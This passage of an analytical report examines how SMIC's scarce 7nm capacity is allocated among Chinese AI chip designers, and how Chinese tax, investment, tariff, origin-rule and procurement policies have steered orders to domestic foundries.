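Central and local governments help determine how much advanced capacity each designer receives, two people told Nikkei. Its sources put Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, Sugon and then other developers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal had reported a stronger intervention, in which authorities were rationing SMIC's output and directing it towards Huawei, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch*.

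In August 2025, sources told the Financial Times that they expected SMIC to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, leaving larger shares for the smaller designers Cambricon, MetaX and Biren. They also expected three new factories to serve Huawei, with the first starting production by the end of 2025. At full output, the three could produce more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time. The factories' ownership was unclear, and Huawei denied planning any of its own.

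Reporting from 2026 supports the Wall Street Journal on which designer comes first. Nikkei still ranked Huawei at the top in February. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate the Chinese AI server market. In July, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than design ability. The new Huawei factories had not removed the shortage either. In March, Reuters described SMIC as the only 7nm producer, which suggests that the factories were late or not yet making chips at that level.

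The Financial Times may still have been right that smaller designers would get more wafers. Cambricon's revenue has grown sharply and T-Head has reportedly shipped hundreds of thousands of chips, which would be difficult if Huawei had taken all the new capacity. The Journal's account could also be right, since Huawei could keep its priority while other designers got more wafers because SMIC's total capacity grew.

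Precise market shares are less reliable. TMTPost's July 2026 column *华为43%，寒武11%* gives Huawei 43% of N+2 capacity and Cambricon 9–11%, but cites no source for the split. It assigns Huawei 15,000 of a planned 70,000 wafers a month, which is 21%, not 43%. It also equates 70,000 wafers a month with 2.6 million AI chips a year, which is only about three chips per wafer.

Designers with no other 7nm supplier have little power to bargain over price. According to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026), SMIC told customers in August 2026 to expect "fairer pricing". SMIC does not publish prices for N+2, so the size of any increase for AI designers is unknown.

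### How much advanced capacity China has

Estimates of advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had forecast that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year. They also estimated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month for its Ascend accelerators. The last column here is based on that estimate of Huawei's needs.

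| Estimate | Covers | Wafers a month | Left after 20,000 for Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikkei's sources, early 2026 | All of China | Under 20,000 | None |
| SemiAnalysis, end of 2025 | SMIC | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | SMIC | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, 2027 | SMIC | 80,000 | 60,000 |

Part of the gap may arise because Nikkei's sources described China's output, while SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity. Output can lag behind capacity because new machines can take months to reach full production. SMIC can also use much of its 14nm equipment for 7nm, so one analyst may count a line as advanced capacity while another counts only the 7nm wafers it produces.

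It is probably a coincidence that 45,000 wafers in SMIC's 8-inch equivalents are exactly 20,000 12-inch wafers, although different wafer sizes would explain the gap. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. With 76 dies per 12-inch wafer and a 40% yield, 45,000 wafers a month would give about 16 million dies a year, but 20,000 would give only about 7 million, which does not fit their statement.

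Huawei's phone processors also use this capacity. The processor it made on N+2 before moving to SMIC's newer N+3 process measured about 140 mm². At the defect rate used earlier, SMIC would get around 325 working chips from each wafer, so 10 million phones a year would require about 2,600 wafers a month. Forty million phones would require over 10,000 wafers a month, half of Nikkei's national figure.

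The other designers need fewer wafers than the length of the queue suggests. If together, including Cambricon, they wanted one million single-die accelerators a year, SMIC would have to set aside about 2,800 to 5,600 wafers a month, at 15 to 30 working dies per wafer. That is 14–28% of national output if we use Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month, and each allocation to Huawei would hurt the other designers. With SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000, the share falls to 5–9%, and SMIC should be able to satisfy everyone.

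The persistent reports of rationing therefore favour the lower estimate, at least for wafers that SMIC can reliably produce. They do not rule out the higher one, since poor yields or dies much larger than in this example would also raise demand for wafers. Patel and colleagues expected HBM, rather than SMIC, to limit Huawei's output in 2026, but a memory shortage would not by itself create a queue at SMIC.

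N+3 may not ease the competition much. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged it unsuitable for large data-centre chips because of low yields, although Nikkei's sources say Huawei's latest Ascend chips already use it. The STEEL team found that N+3 relies on aggressive multi-patterning, in which the foundry exposes a layer several times to draw finer lines. The extra steps take machine time, so if N+2 and N+3 share equipment, moving Huawei's chips to N+3 could leave less capacity for other designers.

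China aims to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, according to Nikkei's sources, one of whom also described a target of 500,000 additional wafers by 2030. The first target would require at least 80,000 more wafers a month. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC's total capacity grew by the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 12-inch wafers. At that rate, SMIC would need more than two years to add that much, even if it devoted all its new capacity to advanced chips. Converting older lines could be faster, but TrendForce points to restrictions on equipment and spare parts, and to less stable production as SMIC switches to Chinese tools.

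### Ways round the queue

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, is preparing a second domestic source of 7nm chips. Its subsidiary Huali planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month at its Fab 6 in Shanghai by the end of 2026, Dawn reports. One of Reuters' sources said Biren was using the line for tape-out, the step in which a designer sends a finished design to be made into a prototype. The line could give Biren an alternative to SMIC, though a prototype is not an order for volume production.

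Even a small line could matter to a designer of that size. At 15 to 30 working dies per wafer, 3,000 wafers a month would yield roughly 540,000 to 1.1 million large dies a year. Huali's yield would probably be lower at first, but even four working dies per wafer would come to about 144,000 a year, more than all the chips and boards Cambricon sold in 2025.

Biren may have to compete with Huawei there as well. Huawei has worked with Hua Hong on the process and plans to move part of its AI chip production from SMIC to Hua Hong, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. The move could fill Huali's first lines, but it would free wafers at SMIC for others. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered several equipment makers to stop some shipments to Fab 6 and another Hua Hong site. Hua Hong may be able to replace the missing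 tools with foreign or Chinese ones, though probably with some delay.

Huawei-linked factories could free SMIC capacity in the same way. According to KrASIA, PengXinWei already serves as a base for Huawei's chip development and pilot production, and Dongguan Guangmao aims to make chips more advanced than 10nm. Patel and colleagues expected such factories to free up SMIC wafers for Cambricon and others. The factories would first have to reach volume production, because a pilot line cannot replace a major SMIC order.

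Designers can also get more accelerators from each wafer by combining several small dies in one package. If a designer splits a 700 mm² accelerator into four 175 mm² dies, the yield at 0.23 defects per square centimetre rises from 20% to about 67%, because each defect ruins only a quarter as much silicon. A wafer would then give about 236 working dies, enough for 59 accelerators instead of 15.

The real gain would be smaller because the dies need extra circuits to communicate, some packages fail during assembly, and designers can already salvage some damaged large dies. But TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a possible route to reasonable yields and large volumes. The Wall Street Journal reported that MetaX has taken a related approach, linking several smaller chips made with older, more accessible technology. Older processes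 would let MetaX avoid the N+2 queue, but its chips would use much more power.

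## Chinese policies that steer orders to domestic foundries

The Chinese government influences where companies have their chips made, though seldom by ordering them to use SMIC. It subsidises factories, taxes some chips from the United States and favours Chinese products when public bodies buy. Official texts set out most of these measures, but the main evidence for limits on foreign AI chips is press reports based on unnamed sources.

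### Tax relief and state investment

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its current chip policy in August 2020. It built on major policies of 2000 and 2011, according to Caixin's *China Steps Up Policy Support for Integrated Circuits and Software* (2020). Four government departments then set out the tax relief in Announcement No. 45 of 2020. The relief depends on how fine a factory's process is and how long the factory will operate. The last column shows the ten-year savings for a chipmaker that earns $100 million a year in taxable profit and would otherwise pay the standard 25% rate.

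| Process | Operating period | Relief | Tax saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm or below | At least 15 years | No tax for ten years | $250m |
| 65nm or below | At least 15 years | No tax for five years, then half rate for five | $187.5m |
| 130nm or below | At least 10 years | No tax for two years, then half rate for three | $87.5m |

A company's tax-free years start when it first makes a profit, but those of a project with separate accounts start when it first earns revenue. A new factory could therefore use up part of its exemption while it is still losing money. The notice was still in a Beijing city policy collection in May 2026, which suggests the relief still applies. Under a 2021 notice on import taxes, chipmakers can also import materials and spare parts duty-free if Chinese suppliers cannot meet their needs.

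This relief does not depend on who the customer is, so SMIC pays the same tax on a wafer for Qualcomm as on one for GigaDevice. Chinese designers also get a smaller tax break, but the notice does not make it conditional on using a Chinese foundry.

The national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, helps SMIC more directly. China has put more than 686 billion yuan into the industry through the fund since 2014, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Under an agreement SMIC announced in May 2020, two phases of the fund together took about 37.6% of SMIC South, SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary for 14nm and finer processes. SMIC kept 38.5%, and Shanghai's own chip funds took the rest.

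SMIC held only 51% of SMNC, a Beijing factory company whose second-largest owner was the Big Fund. In September 2025, according to MERICS, SMIC announced plans to buy the remaining shares and pay for them with new SMIC shares. This would convert the fund's stake in SMNC into a larger stake in SMIC.

Outside investment on this scale let SMIC build more than it could have financed alone. Its monthly capacity was about 520,000 wafers at the end of 2020 and had more than doubled by the third quarter of 2026. But state money is a better explanation for the size of SMIC's factories than for which customers filled them.

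### The origin rule

On 11 April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, the China Semiconductor Industry Association sent its members an urgent notice. It advised importers to declare the location of the wafer factory as a chip's country of origin, whether or not the chip was already packaged. The association, a state-backed trade body, cannot make customs law, but it based its advice on an existing customs principle that a product originates where processing changes its four-digit tariff code, according to *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025).

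A chip made in Texas and packaged in Malaysia therefore counts as American, while an Nvidia processor made in Taiwan does not (CGTN, *China's tariff on chips is not as widespread as you might think*, 2025). The next table applies the rule to a chip priced at $1, ignoring value-added tax. China charges no ordinary import duty on most chips, so the costs differ only by the extra tariff on American goods.

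| Situation | Extra tariff | Chip from a US factory | Same design from SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 12 April 2025, without an exemption | 125% | $2.25 | $1.00 |
| With the April 2025 exemption | 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Without an exemption, since mid-May 2025 | 10% | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| If the suspended part of the tariff returned | 34% | $1.34 | $1.00 |

Under the rule, a designer could avoid the tariff just as well by using TSMC in Taiwan as by using a Chinese factory, and most fabless American designers already used TSMC. Silicon UK's *China Exempts Outsourced Chips From Tariffs* nonetheless raised the possibility at the time that the rule could attract foreign brands to Chinese factories. *The implementation of China's new chip import regulations* (Zhou, Wu and Gu, 2025) describes companies with their own American factories, such as Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel and Micron,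 as the most exposed. These companies could not quickly move their products to another company's production lines.

The full tariff on most chips lasted about two weeks. CNN's *China quietly rolls back retaliatory tariffs on some US-made semiconductors* reported that in late April an import agent filing a routine declaration found that customs had cut the rate to zero for eight kinds of chip. The eight kinds covered most semiconductors except memory. Wency Chen of the South China Morning Post relayed a report by the business magazine *Caijing* that importers could reclaim duties paid between 10 and 24 April. *Caijing* soon took its article down, and the government did not publicly confirm the exemption, according to Trivium China's *Exemptions or no exemptions?* (2025).

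In May 2025 China and the United States agreed a truce. China cut its extra tariff on U.S. goods to 10% and suspended another 24 percentage points. It renewed the suspension for a year in November 2025 and for two more months in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of 24 pct additional tariff on U.S. goods* (2026). The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027.

China's tariff exclusions have a separate deadline just before that. They stay valid until 31 December 2026, according to the White House's account of the November 2025 trade deal, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). It is unclear whether these include the unannounced chip exemption. If both lapsed, American-made chips would bear the 34% rate.

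Early trade figures do not show the rule driving American-made chips out of China. Imports of American analog chips reached a record in July 2025, at more than four times the level of a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Picture This* (2025). The rule itself may explain some of the increase, because importers may previously have declared American-made chips packaged in Malaysia or the Philippines as products of those countries. Buyers may also have been stockpiling while the truce lasted.

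American tariffs could have the opposite effect, making SMIC less attractive to foreign brands for products sold in the United States. In December 2025 the US government accused China of unfair practices in the chip industry but delayed additional tariffs until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

### The inquiry into American analog chips

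China's commerce ministry opened an anti-dumping inquiry into American analog chips on 13 September 2025, the day before trade talks in Madrid. Countries can impose an extra duty on goods they find were dumped, meaning exported at unfairly low prices. The inquiry covers interface chips, which pass data between components, and gate drivers, which switch power transistors on and off. China Daily reported that it is limited to chips made on mature processes, 40nm and above.

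A provincial industry association had asked for the inquiry. It submitted evidence that imports of these chips rose 37% from 2022 to 2024 while their prices fell 52%, according to Yicai's *China Launches Probes of US Chip Sector*. If the first figure measures volume, their total value fell by about a third. The case also had a diplomatic purpose. The commerce ministry began its explanation by accusing the United States of abusing export controls.

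China's Ministry of Commerce expected to finish its anti-dumping investigation by 13 September 2026, with a possible six-month extension. But in November 2025 the White House announced that China would end its investigations of American chip companies, including anti-dumping investigations. The ministry still closed a consultation in the case on 28 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce closes consultation on anti-dumping investigation*. It is unclear whether the ministry has formally ended the investigation.

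Even a duty would probably have shifted only a modest amount of business. Wei (2025), in *China Probe on US Analog Chips Could Unlock USD350 Million Market*, put the opportunity for Chinese manufacturers at about 2.5 billion yuan ($350 million). According to the broker Guosen Securities, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Monolithic Power Systems had about $8.2 billion in sales in China in fiscal 2025, so the opportunity equals only about 4% of their sales there.

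Prices have since risen, which weakens the complaint about dumping. Analog Devices raised prices by an average of about 15% in February 2026 and announced a second increase for September, according to 金融界's *净利暴增368%！模拟芯片集体爆发* (2026). *Texas Instruments sees China EV surge and rising analog prices* (Chen, 2026) reported the first analog price increases at Texas Instruments in years.

### Chinese-designed and Chinese-made chips

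A policy that favours "domestic" chips helps SMIC only if "domestic" refers to where a chip is made, as it does under the origin rule. In reports about AI chips, the word usually means that a Chinese company designed the chip, even if a foreign foundry made it.

| Chip | Chinese-designed | Chinese-made | American under the origin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analog chip from a Texas factory | No | No | Yes |
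| Nvidia accelerator from TSMC in Taiwan | No | No | No |
| Kunlunxin's first chip, from Samsung | Yes | No | No |
| Qualcomm's Snapdragon 410, from SMIC | No | Yes | No |
| T-Head's Zhenwu accelerator | Yes | Probably | No |

A preference for Chinese-designed chips would help Kunlunxin even if Samsung kept making its chips, while a preference for Chinese-made chips would help Qualcomm if it ordered from SMIC. The distinction now matters less for AI accelerators because American rules largely stop Chinese designers from using foreign foundries, so a data centre that buys a new Chinese-designed accelerator is likely to be buying one made by SMIC. At mature nodes, a Chinese designer can still benefit from a preference for Chinese designs while ordering its wafers in Taiwan.

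### Rules and guidance that create buyers

China's procurement preference applies to finished products. The State Council's General Office issued the rule on 30 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. When domestic and foreign products compete for a government contract, the buyer deducts 20% from the domestic bid before comparing prices, so a domestic bidder can charge almost 25% more and still rank as cheaper. For example, a domestic server offered at 120,000 yuan counts as 96,000, which is less than a foreign one at 100,000.

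To qualify for the preference, a product must be made in China. The finance ministry will set minimum shares of Chinese components for different products over several years. Until it does for servers, production in China is generally enough. A server built in China around a processor from TSMC could therefore qualify, so the preference does little for SMIC now. Strict component rules could make it much more valuable to SMIC.

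In December 2023 a state testing agency published a list of approved processors for government computers, all from Chinese designers. The Financial Times reported that procurement guidelines based on the list would phase out Intel and AMD processors. The list creates work for SMIC only when the Chinese designers have their chips made in China.

The reported limits on AI chips in data centres go further. In November 2025, Reuters' sources described guidance requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The government has not published the guidance, so its exact definition of a domestic chip is unknown.

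Officials have also discouraged private companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. That September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, though the regulator did not publish that instruction.

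This pressure has not amounted to a complete ban. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm IDC cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). It still had 34% of the market, compared with 28% for Huawei, 7% for T-Head and 5% for Cambricon. The fall works out to about 530,000 units. American controls limited what Nvidia could supply while Chinese officials discouraged buyers, so the shipment figures cannot show how much of the fall each side caused.

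Some local governments also make Chinese chips cheaper to run. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips. Its sources estimated that these chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. With the full 50% cut, that electricity would cost 65–75% as much as with an unsubsidised H20. It is unclear how widely the subsidies still applied in late 2026.

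### What caused the shift

Most of these demand-side measures came too late to explain most of SMIC's shift to Chinese customers. Chinese companies already accounted for 84.6% of its revenue in 2024, before the origin notice, the data-centre guidance or the procurement preference. Earlier American controls, state investment and ordinary commercial reasons are more likely explanations.

The argument that American controls moved orders to SMIC more than Chinese policy did is strongest for AI accelerators. Tax relief and the Big Fund already existed when TSMC was making chips for Cambricon and Moore Threads, but they had not brought that work to SMIC. The Entity List did, by leaving both designers with no other foundry to use. Chinese policy then increased demand for their chips by discouraging purchases from Nvidia.

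This captive market cannot account for most of SMIC's growth. SMIC's five largest customers paid it about $3.3 billion in 2025. Even if all five were Chinese companies that could use no other foundry, other Chinese customers still paid about $4.6 billion, more than twice SMIC's total Chinese revenue in 2018. Those other customers probably include some smaller AI designers, but most of SMIC's documented business is on mature nodes, where Chinese designers could generally still use foreign foundries.

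American controls may have influenced those designers indirectly. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, a company making ordinary power chips had reason to worry that it might be next, and moving some orders to SMIC would have offered some protection. SMIC does not publish its customers' reasons for ordering, so the size of this effect is unknown.

There is also good evidence that China would have built the market without American controls. The Big Fund dates from 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Yu Xiekang told the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2020) that support had grown broader and stronger with each policy since 2000. China would probably have expanded its mature-node factories anyway.

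But the scale of that support was partly a response to the United States. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, linked China's concern about chip supply in 2020 to the restrictions on Huawei. Chinese policy also has not closed the mature-node market to foreign companies. Three American analog companies earned $8.2 billion in China in fiscal 2025, slightly more than SMIC received from all its Chinese customers that year. The figures are not directly comparable, since the American companies sold finished chips and SMIC sold mostly wafers, but they show that Chinese buyers could still choose foreign suppliers.

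Commercial reasons better explain orders at mature nodes. A nearby foundry can be easier to work with, and a buyer may accept a somewhat higher price for a more secure supply. In 2026 a shortage of foundry capacity added to SMIC's appeal. TSMC and Samsung were reducing their 8-inch capacity, and 金融界 reported a forecast that the world total would shrink by 2.4% that year. Hua Hong was running at nearly 103% of its stated capacity in the second quarter, according to Global Times, so Chinese designers had few other domestic options.

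The 2026 shortage cannot explain the earlier rise, however, and the previous cycle suggests that Chinese and foreign customers behave differently. SMIC's revenue from outside China was similar in 2018 and 2025, but it rose and fell in between. The company's annual reports imply that it was about $1.9 billion in 2022 and fell by a third in 2023, when the global shortage had turned into a glut. Chinese revenue fell only about 6% that year. Many foreign customers seem to have used SMIC when capacity was scarce, while Chinese customers mostly stayed when they could more easily have gone elsewhere.

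Low prices and concern about supply may have kept Chinese chip designers at SMIC. State funding helped SMIC build the capacity that made low prices possible, and American controls made the concern about supply more serious. At mature nodes, then, designers most likely chose SMIC for commercial reasons that both governments had strengthened. For AI accelerators, American controls were probably decisive, because the designers had chosen TSMC when they could.
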